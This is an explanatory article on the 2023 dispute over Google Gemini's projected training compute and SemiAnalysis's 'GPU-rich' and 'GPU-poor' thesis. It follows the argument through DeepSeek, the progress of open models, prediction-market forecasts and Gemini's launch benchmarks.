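# Google Gemini and the "GPU-rich" argument in late August 2023

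## Background: what was known about Gemini by August 2023

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Google announced it in May 2023 and released the first version in December. Between those dates, people outside the company had only hints of how powerful it would be, and in the last week of August those hints led to a public argument.

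On 28 August Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, forecast that before the end of the year Google would exceed the training computation of GPT-4, its rival OpenAI's leading model, by a factor of five. Patel and Nishball write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. They also made the larger claim that AI developers were dividing into a few "GPU-rich" firms with tens of thousands of the right chips and many "GPU-poor" ones with far fewer. On X, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked the post and Patel answered him. By 29 August Business Insider had covered the quarrel in *AI bros are at war* (2023).

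Around 31 August, Zvi Mowshowitz covered the forecast in *AI #27*, subtitled "Portents of Gemini", in his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. His weekly issues collect AI news, research and online arguments, with his comments on each. This one had more than twenty headings, with only a few paragraphs on Gemini. Mowshowitz repeated SemiAnalysis's figures and added that they were about what he would have expected.

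### Training compute and the chips that supply it

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, the model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. This process repeats over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. A single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Writers in 2023 often called this total "FLOPS", though FLOP/s strictly means operations per second.

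There are two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out the correction takes about four more operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

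The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed achieved × time

Nvidia's A100 chip can perform at most about 312 trillion FLOP per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. A thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need about a month to do the computation used to train GPT-3. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has and how fast they are can use the same method to calculate the most training computation it could do in a given time, even if the company discloses nothing about the model.

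The chips come in two main kinds. GPUs (graphics processing units) were first made for video games, and they suit AI because they do thousands of small calculations at once. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that AI developers use, and in 2023 the ones in demand were the A100 and its faster successor, the H100. Google designs the other kind, TPUs (tensor processing units). It runs them in its data centres and rents them out through its cloud business, and it does the same with Nvidia's GPUs, as Patel and Nishball noted. The distinction mattered that summer because Nvidia's chips were scarce and Google, which had its own, depended on them less than its rivals did. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely shared post on the market for them, opened by saying that a shortage of GPUs might be holding back AI as a whole.

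Training compute mattered because for several years it had been a decent guide to a model's quality. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew together, across many orders of magnitude. Patel and Nishball made the same point with an example in which OpenAI overtook Google. Early in 2020 Google presented a model called Meena, which had 1.7 times the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 8.5 times the training data. Multiplying the two gives their figure of more than 14 times the compute. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which by their count had over 65 times Meena's parameters and 60 times its tokens, and so used around 4,000 times the compute. They called the difference in performance "massive".

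These multiples are rough because they count the training text only once, and a developer who trains on the same text many times uses far more compute than that count implies. They still show that the fivefold increase forecast in August was modest compared with the jumps that had first made the case for scale.

A model's performance depends on more than compute. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of one of its earlier ones on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute, and the smaller model did better. Performance also depends on the quality of the data, the design of the network, and the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. One reader of the SemiAnalysis post, quoted by Business Insider, objected that five times the compute didn't make a model five times better and was "not necessarily correlated to quality". That goes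 too far, since compute and quality had been correlated for years, but nobody could say how much better a model with five times GPT-4's compute would be. A Hacker News user in the same article reasonably wanted to see Gemini beat GPT-4 at actual tasks first.

### Google's position in 2023

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was still the leading model in August. It ranked first on the leaderboard that Mowshowitz used to settle his prediction markets. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 were some distance behind, and there was another large gap between them and everything else. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in the same month as GPT-4. In May it moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, and Google (2023) described the updated Bard as much better at reasoning and mathematics. Three months later, Mowshowitz wrote that "Bard still sucks" and counted it among the products that companies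 had released even though their answers regularly included nonsense. That was one critic's opinion, but few people following the field would have picked Bard over GPT-4.

Google had done much of the research behind large language models. Its researchers published the Transformer, the network design these models use, in 2017. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later wrote an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats The World", from which SemiAnalysis took its headline. According to Patel and Nishball, Shazeer predicted that language models would become part of daily life and dominate the world's computing, and Google's decision-makers mostly ignored him or laughed. They wrote that Google had everything it needed but "fumbled the bag".

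Google responded by merging its two large AI research groups. One was Google Brain, which had grown up inside the company since 2011, and the other was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, combined them into a single unit called Google DeepMind in April 2023. Slashdot's *How Google is Planning To Beat OpenAI* (2023), an extract from an article in the technology publication The Information, describes the merger as unusual because the teams had different cultures and code, and presents Gemini as a test of the merger.

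The Decoder's *Google's next-generation AI model "Gemini" to launch this fall*, a longer summary of the same article, reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis led the Gemini team. He was supported by DeepMind executives Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu, and by Jeff Dean, the former head of Google Brain. DeepMind had dropped its own planned competitor to ChatGPT, codenamed "Goodall", in favour of the joint project. The DeepMind and Google Brain teams had still not agreed on a remote work policy or on which technology to use for training their models.

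(That leadership has since broken up. On 5 August 2026, according to Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Google announced an overhaul in which Hassabis gave up day-to-day operations and Dean and Vinyals left for a new company.)

### The public evidence on Gemini

Google first discussed Gemini publicly on 10 May at I/O, its annual developer conference. It said the model was "still in training". Google had designed Gemini from the start to be multimodal, able to handle data such as images as well as text, to work efficiently with outside software tools, and to allow for later additions such as memory and planning. Google said it would offer the model in several sizes after fine-tuning and safety tests, as it did with PaLM 2, which came in four sizes, the smallest able to run on a phone.

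This information came directly from Google, and there was little reason to doubt that the model existed, that training had begun or that there would be several sizes. But Google was also promoting a product, and it gave no test results to support its claim of "impressive multimodal capabilities not seen in prior models". It also gave no release date, parameter count or figure for chips or compute.

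On 26 June, Hassabis discussed Gemini in an interview with Wired, which Slashdot summarised in *Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*. Gemini was a large language model like GPT-4, and Hassabis expected it to be more capable than the system behind ChatGPT. His team would combine it with techniques from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, hoping to give it the ability to plan and solve problems.

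BGR's *Here's Why Google Thinks Its Gemini AI Will Surpass ChatGPT* explained to general readers two techniques that AlphaGo relied on. In reinforcement learning, a program gets feedback on how well its decisions turn out and adjusts itself to do better. In Monte Carlo tree search, it simulates sequences of moves before choosing one, scores the resulting positions, and spends more effort on the branches that score well. A language model might do something similar by drafting several lines of reasoning, scoring them and pursuing the best. The difficulty is in the scoring, because no rule determines whether an essay is good or a plan is wise in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won.

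Hassabis didn't explain how Gemini would get around this. He said that "at a high level" the model could be thought of as combining the strengths of both kinds of system, and he mentioned other innovations without describing them. Because he ran the project, the interview is good evidence of what DeepMind intended. But he was also promoting a product that was still months away, against a rival that had beaten Google to the market, so the interview is weak evidence of what DeepMind had working.

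The Information's article followed in mid-August and was the most detailed of the three. Much of it came from one unnamed person involved in developing Gemini, who described a group of models that would create images as well as text, which nobody had reported before. Hundreds of people were working towards an autumn release. According to Slashdot's extract, Google employees had also discussed using Gemini to analyse charts and to control software by text or voice command. Google planned to put the models into Bard, Docs and Slides, and to sell access to outside developers through its cloud business.

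The Decoder also relayed reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was helping to train and evaluate the models, and that the training data included transcripts of YouTube videos. Google's lawyers were reportedly watching the data closely, and the team had to remove material from copyrighted books. The team had also trained the model on offensive content by mistake, and The Decoder supposed that this had probably forced the team to redo part of the work.

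Parts of the anonymous insider's account matched what Google had already said in public. The new parts, including image generation and the autumn date, could also have been right, but readers couldn't assess the source. The Decoder's own guesses need more caution. It suggested that "a group of large AI models" might mean Gemini would combine several expert networks, as people believed GPT-4 did, or that it would come in different sizes, which Google had promised in May. It also suggested that training on YouTube transcripts might let Gemini generate simple video, which is a stretch because transcripts are text.

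Other details were rumours. The Decoder mentioned earlier talk of at least a trillion parameters and tens of thousands of TPUs. That month, *AI update* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, listed 16,384 of Google's newest TPUs, 65 trillion tokens of training data, a December release, and five times the computing power of GPT-4. None of these figures had a named source. The fivefold figure is the same one SemiAnalysis published, so it can't count as independent support.

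Even taken together, the rumours do not establish how much compute Gemini's training used. A trillion parameters and 65 trillion tokens would imply about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times GPT-3's total. The true figure could be several times lower if only part of the network worked on each token, as in the mixture-of-experts designs The Decoder referred to. One cannot calculate a total from the chip count without also knowing how long the chips ran and what fraction of their peak speed the developers achieved.

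Even people who followed AI closely had trouble with more basic questions. In a comment on the copy of *AI #27* at the discussion site LessWrong, one reader said they did not know who was in charge of Gemini or who was in charge of its safety. The Decoder had already reported who was in charge of Gemini. Someone replied to the safety question by praising the thinking of Google DeepMind's safety team, but said the team's influence over Gemini was unclear.

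By late August there had been a company announcement, an on-the-record interview and a report from inside the project, but none of them gave a figure for Gemini's training compute. OpenAI hadn't published one for GPT-4 either, so any comparison of the two models' training compute needed outside estimates for both. Patel and Nishball made such a comparison, and Patel said his data on Google's chips came from one of the company's suppliers.

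## Evidence from chip supply: the case for GPU-rich and GPU-poor

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), which contained a leaked memo by a Google researcher who thought open-source developers would outcompete both companies. Patel and Ahmad added that they disagreed. The August post argued roughly the opposite of the memo, saying that the firms with the most chips would pull ahead and that most open-source developers were wasting their time.

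### The argument

Patel and Nishball began by claiming that developers fall into two groups by their access to compute, with few in between. The top group consisted of a handful of firms with at least 20,000 A100 or H100 chips. Researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta would have the most compute per person, and individuals could get hundreds or thousands of GPUs for side projects. Patel and Nishball predicted that a few of these firms and several Chinese ones would have more than 100,000 chips by the end of 2024.

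The two analysts also thought this advantage would reinforce itself, because access to chips attracts researchers. For about four months, top researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area had been boasting about how many GPUs they had, and this was affecting where they chose to work. Meta, which was due to have the second-largest stock of H100s, used it in recruiting. The analysts based these claims on what they had heard around the industry. Later that year, on the Latent Space podcast episode *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, Patel described someone at a start-up who was thrilled to have 512 H100s arriving in August, when by Patel's count Nvidia was selling about 530,000 that quarter.

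Everyone else was GPU-poor. Patel and Nishball complained that these developers spent countless hours fine-tuning models (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) on GPUs with too little memory. The developers trained small models on the output of large ones, then competed on leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. They mostly built on Meta's LLaMA models, which are "dense", meaning they use every parameter for every token, while the leading laboratories had moved to mixture-of-experts designs.

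The post advised open-source developers to adopt mixture-of-experts designs and speculative decoding, in which a process that uses little compute drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. It also advised them to build better tests and compile clean training sets of more than 10 trillion tokens. Otherwise, the analysts saw no way for open source to compete with the commercial giants.

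They also counted Hugging Face, Databricks and Together as GPU-poor. Hugging Face runs a site where developers share models, Databricks sells data software and had just bought the model developer MosaicML for $1.3 billion, and Together rents out computing power and runs open models for customers. All three had excellent researchers and plenty of demand, but only thousands of H100s on the way. Nvidia supplied nearly all their compute and also competed with them through its own cloud service. Hugging Face and Together had raised too little to train even models one generation behind the best. Databricks might catch up if it spent about as much on hardware as it had on MosaicML. They called Europe's start-ups and government-backed supercomputers "completely uncompetitive".

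The commercial evidence is weaker than it sounds. The analysts listed 18 announced customers of Nvidia's service but admitted they didn't know how much revenue those customers brought in.

Google was the most GPU-rich company because of its TPUs. The post's chart compared the advanced chips that Google and OpenAI would add each quarter, using assumptions that favoured OpenAI. It assumed OpenAI's total would quadruple over two years, but counted only one new chip for Google, the TPUv5, and left out the company's existing TPUs, its smaller TPUv5e and the Nvidia GPUs it used internally. If Google still came out far ahead, the ranking didn't depend on a precise count. The details of the chart and Gemini's training systems are behind a paywall, so the public can't check how the chips ordered translate into compute available for Gemini.

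### Two versions of the forecast

The main forecast, five times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2023, was for pre-training, the long first stage of training that used most of the compute at the time. The current text of Patel and Nishball's post gives 20 times for the end of 2024. An older stored copy has the same number, and Mowshowitz quoted that figure within days of publication.

However, an undated excerpt from Patel and Nishball on the Lifeboat Foundation's website gives the 2024 figure as 100 times, although the surrounding sentences are the same. The free part of the post has no correction notice, and neither version includes an explanation for the difference. The five-times forecast for 2023 is the same in every version, and 20 times is the better documented figure for 2024.

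### From chips to training time

A calculation shows what the threshold of 20,000 chips meant in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose that a developer achieves 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed, which is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for an A100 and about 10¹⁵ for an H100. For 20,000 A100s:

20,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

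2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days

The same method gives the other times below.

| Chips | GPT-4's compute | 5 times GPT-4 | 20 times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 3.3 years | 17 years | 67 years |
| 4,000 H100s | 5 months | 2.1 years | 8.3 years |
| 20,000 A100s | 97 days | 1.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 20,000 H100s | 30 days | 5 months | 1.7 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 days | 30 days | 4 months |

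The 97 days is close to the figure Patel and his hosts used on Latent Space, 20,000 A100s for three months. This is only weak confirmation, since OpenAI has published neither number and outside estimates may draw on the same leaks. The result also depends on the assumed speed. Patel called 60 per cent decent for A100s and 40 to 45 per cent typical for H100s, and at 60 per cent the A100 run would take 65 days.

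The table supports the main point about small start-ups. A company with 500 H100s would need more than three years to match GPT-4's compute, and by then nobody would want the model. The argument is less clear for mid-sized companies such as Together, which had announced about 4,000 H100s and which Patel still considered relatively GPU-poor. If Together could have linked them all and stopped serving customers, it could have matched GPT-4's compute in five months. That would have been a bad way to run the business, but the possibility is hard to reconcile with the claim that such firms couldn't train a model one generation behind.

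These times cover a single successful run, but a developer also needs chips for the experiments that come before it. This point was later central to the DeepSeek case.

### Objections and replies

Altman responded on X that Google had got "that semianalysis guy" to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart". Patel replied that the data came from a Google supplier, "and we made the chart", as Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*. Altman hadn't disputed any particular number. Patel's reply addressed the accusation that the chart was Google's, but readers couldn't verify his account.

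On the podcast, Patel explained that Google keeps its TPU count secret, even from most people at Google DeepMind, so SemiAnalysis tracks orders through the companies that assemble, test and help design the hardware. This is a sensible way to estimate how many chips Google will receive, but it is much weaker evidence of how many will train one model, because suppliers don't decide how Google divides its chips among research, its own products and cloud customers.

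The complaint that five times the compute doesn't make a model five times better is a fair criticism of the headline, "Gemini Smashes GPT-4 By 5X", which omits what the five refers to. The text does specify pre-training FLOPS. Patel later agreed that data matters and made the narrower claim that a larger model will do better given the same data. That is reasonable, but it means chip counts can predict which company will lead only if the rivals' data and methods are about equally good.

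Hugging Face's chief technology officer responded by jokingly calling himself "unapologetically GPU-middle-class", according to Turing Post's *FOD#17*. The company had just raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. Patel and Nishball thought the valuation was too high for the company to raise the money it needed. Their classification has a weakness that the joke hints at, since a firm with several thousand H100s doesn't fit neatly into either of their two groups.

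Patel and Nishball had accused Hugging Face of tricking the open-source movement into building models that were useless for real work. Nathan Lambert, who worked at the company and had contributed to its Open LLM Leaderboard, gave a fuller reply in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. He argued that people mainly used the leaderboard to discover models. A new model from an unknown group has almost no downloads, and a small company can't easily afford to test hundreds of candidates itself. Serious users treated the scores as a starting point and ran their own tests. The evaluation data was public, and users reported suspicious results.

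Lambert also questioned the business argument. Many companies succeed by adapting models for customers and don't need to train general ones, and Meta was doing far more to sustain open-source AI than Hugging Face or Together. He thought declining to buy huge numbers of GPUs might even be the right decision, because companies that bought them could be out of business before their two-to-four-year chip contracts ended.

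Patel repeated his criticism in an interview that Lambert quotes. He said that developers were training models on the answers to the tests and then announcing that they had matched GPT-4, and that Hugging Face should either remove the leaderboard or raise its standards a lot. Lambert defends the leaderboard by explaining why one is useful, but he doesn't show that this one measured the right things.

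Mowshowitz was puzzled for a different reason, doubting that the leaderboard could be so bad when it ranked GPT-4 first. He was probably thinking of the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, which fits his description and which Lambert recommended checking alongside Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face doesn't test closed models on its leaderboard because outsiders couldn't reproduce the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese LLMs storm Hugging Face's chatbot benchmark leaderboard*, an article on the 2024 version. If he did confuse the two, his doubt has no bearing on the criticism. He acknowledged that the scores might overstate how good open models were, and said he was never tempted to use one for everyday tasks.

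Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard with a harder one in June 2024. The forum user erek noted in *Chinese AI tops Hugging Face's revamped chatbot leaderboard* that a Slashdot summary said the old version was "deemed too easy to game". Patel and Nishball were mostly right on this point.

### DeepSeek

The best-known challenge to the GPU-poor argument came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run or modify them. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

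According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

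Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. The numbers are consistent, though. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* works through the same calculation and finds that DeepSeek achieved only about 23 per cent of its chips' peak speed, so if the cost of the run was surprising at all, it was surprisingly high.

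The costs left out of the $5.6 million are more important. DeepSeek said plainly that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and smaller experiments. The figure also prices chips by the hour, as if DeepSeek had rented them. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the US restricted exports.

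Those estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which coined "GPU-rich", and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed them. But DeepSeek clearly had more than the 2,048 chips used in the V3 run, and its chief executive said that bans on shipping advanced chips were its problem and that money never had been. If DeepSeek had even half the chips SemiAnalysis estimated, it met the 2023 definition of GPU-rich, which would make it a bad example of a GPU-poor firm beating GPU-rich ones.

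DeepSeek V3's final training run used about a tenth of the 20,000-chip threshold, and half as many chips as Together had announced in 2023. DeepSeek had also done much of what Patel and Nishball told open-source developers to do. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model trained on well over 10 trillion tokens, and it predicts several tokens at once in a way that allows speculative decoding. Patel and Nishball were right about which methods would work, but gave too little weight to how far those methods would reduce the chips needed for the final run.

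In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason step by step. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, which scored higher on six of the eleven benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for both. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, though Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

The training figures for R1 came out later, and headlines again made them look like the cost of the whole model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 H800s running for about 198 hours for a first version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours for R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare data. That is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, the figure in TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. It covers only the training added to V3, not V3 itself or the trial runs on a smaller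 model using A100s.

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek was keeping R1's compute quiet because the number would reveal how many GPUs it had. The number turned out to be small. Epoch AI had estimated that the same work cost about $1 million, which was too high but much closer to the truth than SemiAnalysis's guess.

DeepSeek's efficiency was also part of a longer trend. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would need a sixteenth of the compute after two years, and the start-up with 500 H100s could train it in about 11 weeks, though the GPU-rich would have better models by then.

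### What became of the GPU-poor

The companies Patel and Nishball named did better than the two had expected, mostly through work other than training frontier models. Hugging Face became the central place to publish open models and hosts more than 200,000 that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Together runs models that other companies have trained, and Epoch AI has used it to test several leading Chinese models. Databricks did train a large mixture-of-experts model, DBRX, released in March 2024, but Meta's Llama 3 overtook it within weeks.

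Running other people's models has become a big business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, another company that does this, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. In 2023 Patel and Nishball had called the commercial possibilities of a GPU-poor environment "mostly irrelevant".

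They were also too harsh on Europe. Within months Patel praised Mistral, a French start-up, for training an excellent model on relatively few GPUs. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a cybersecurity evaluation, Mistral Large 4 tied with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the top score on one stage. One stage of one test doesn't make Mistral a leader overall, but "completely uncompetitive" is no longer a fair description.

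Being GPU-rich did not guarantee success either. Inflection was on the 2023 list, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Meta had an enormous stock of chips, but its Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. Google's TPUs proved as valuable as the post had claimed. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that the two best models of the time, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, ran mostly on TPUs and Amazon's equivalent chips. Yet by August 2026 Patel and his colleagues no longer counted Google among the frontier developers.

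Open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, they trailed by about three months on average in October 2025 and by four months in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer gaps on specific skills, including six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026 and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026) finds no visible tendency for the closed models to pull away.

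Cloutier and colleagues, who include Patel, divide the history of language models into three eras. They find that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first leading closed model. Most recently, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. This trend rests on only three data points, and better closed models are usually out by the time an open model matches the first one of an era. Developers can also train models for public benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the combined benchmark score, but SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for its own work.

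The compute figures are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the 2023 argument. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. GPT-5 used perhaps eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

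Part of the explanation is that followers can copy methods that a richer company has already shown to work, and can train on the output of its models, as Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek did with OpenAI's. The open models that have come closest are also mostly from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are well funded and have large engineering teams, unlike the hobbyists with gaming GPUs whom Patel and Nishball had mocked.

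## Forecasts for Gemini and how they turned out

Mowshowitz opened *AI #27* by writing that, by all reports, Gemini looked "substantially superior to GPT-4" and that Google planned to release it in December. He cited Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Its users gave Gemini an 82 per cent chance of coming out in 2023 and about the same chance of being better than GPT-4 on release. Mowshowitz expected both to happen.

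SemiAnalysis's forecasts of 5 and then 20 times GPT-4's compute impressed him less. He responded "that's it?", because he would have thought things were accelerating at least that fast, especially at Google. He expected Gemini to be a big deal, but only as big as anyone following the field should already have expected.

Mowshowitz also repeated a claim that OpenAI might train GPT-5 that autumn and release it as early as December. The market he cited put the probability at 13 per cent. He wrote that a release that early would mean OpenAI had lied about its progress, the model didn't deserve the name GPT-5, or the company had abandoned even the safety checks it did on GPT-4.

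### What a market price can show

On a yes-or-no question, a trader can buy a share that pays one unit if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. If the share costs 0.82, someone who thinks the chance is 90 per cent expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 70 per cent expects to profit by betting on no, which pushes it down. The price therefore combines the traders' opinions, with more influence for those who stake more.

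Forecasts from play-money markets with few traders can be rough. Manifold gave new users 1,000 units to bet with, and the most successful trader on one question about whether Gemini would outperform GPT-4 made a profit of only 266. Some traders also have privileged information. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, people with such information bet on GPT-4's launch, and one of them lost after betting everything on a date that OpenAI allegedly missed.

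A price also applies only to the question as worded. *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality*, a Manifold question about the end of 2024, required Google both to match OpenAI's best model and to cut into ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market, so its price was not a forecast of model quality alone. The question resolved no because Google had met only one condition.

One outcome can't prove that 82 per cent was the right probability, since events with that probability should fail to happen almost one time in five. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 82 per cent scores 0.03 if the event happens and 0.67 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

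### Was fivefold growth fast?

Some arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's "that's it?". OpenAI released GPT-4 about 34 months after it published GPT-3 in May 2020. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute by GPT-3's total gives the growth over that time:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.1 × 10²³) ≈ 68

68^(12/34) ≈ 4.4

The compute used to train OpenAI's leading model had grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year. The trend's projection for the end of 2023 depends on the starting date. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for eight months after training it, so the table includes both the training date and the release date.

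| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from GPT-4's release | 3 times GPT-4 | 14 times |
| Trend from the end of GPT-4's training | 9 times | 38 times |
| SemiAnalysis's forecast | 5 times | 20 times |

The forecast falls between the two trend lines in both years. The rise from 5 times to 20 times in a year is fourfold, slightly below the trend whichever start date is used. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but Mowshowitz was right that SemiAnalysis had forecast roughly normal growth.

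### The release

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, just after news outlets reported that it had postponed the launch until January. SiliconANGLE (2023) suggested that the reports might have come from Google's plan to release the model in phases. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) described three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for general use and Nano for phones. Bard began using a version of Pro that day, and developers got access to Pro a week later.

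Ultra wasn't ready for the public because Google was still doing safety checks and further training. Google released it on 8 February 2024, when it renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and offered Ultra to subscribers for $19.99 a month (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*).

The release forecast therefore came true for the Gemini family but not for its strongest model. The creator of another Manifold question, *Will Google Gemini's parameter count be public?*, counted 13 December as the release date. Using that date, the 82 per cent forecast scores 0.03. The 13 per cent forecast for GPT-5 scores 0.02, since OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025.

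### Gemini's benchmark results

Whether Gemini beat GPT-4 is harder to settle. *Gemini*, Google's launch technical report, reported that Ultra had set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks: 10 of 12 text and reasoning tests and all 20 tests involving images, video or speech.

Google gave the most publicity to Ultra's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Ultra scored 90.04 per cent and was the first model to pass the exam creators' estimate of 89.8 per cent for human experts. The Gemini Team compared this with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4 per cent, but the two models had answered the questions in different ways.

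GPT-4's 86.4 per cent came from "5-shot" prompting, in which the model is given five example questions with their answers before the question it has to answer. For Ultra's 90.04 per cent, Google had the model answer each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the attempts agreed, Google used the answer they agreed on. Otherwise, it used a single answer that the model gave without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement by testing on a separate set of questions.

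The Gemini Team did publish both models' scores with both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts with reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 scored higher when both models answered directly, but Ultra scored higher when both got 32 attempts. It was fair to report that Ultra gained more from the extra reasoning, but misleading to compare Ultra's score using its best method with GPT-4's score using a simpler one. The comparison with humans is also weak, because Ultra beat the expert estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point on an exam whose answer key is wrong for perhaps 2 per cent of the questions.

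On most of the other text tests the difference was small. Ultra scored 53.2 per cent against GPT-4's 52.9 on competition mathematics, and 83.6 against 83.1 on hard reasoning tasks. Its lead looked bigger in programming, at 74.4 per cent against 67.0 on the public HumanEval test, but was only one point on Natural2Code, a new programming test that Google had kept off the web. This may be partly because OpenAI had reported the 67.0 earlier, while Google ran GPT-4 on Natural2Code itself in November 2023.

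GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 95.3 per cent to 87.8. The Gemini Team suggested that training data could explain such differences. When they briefly trained Ultra on text from websites related to the test, its score rose to 96.0 per cent with slightly different prompting. This is a good reason not to read much into small differences on any public test, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had trained on similar text.

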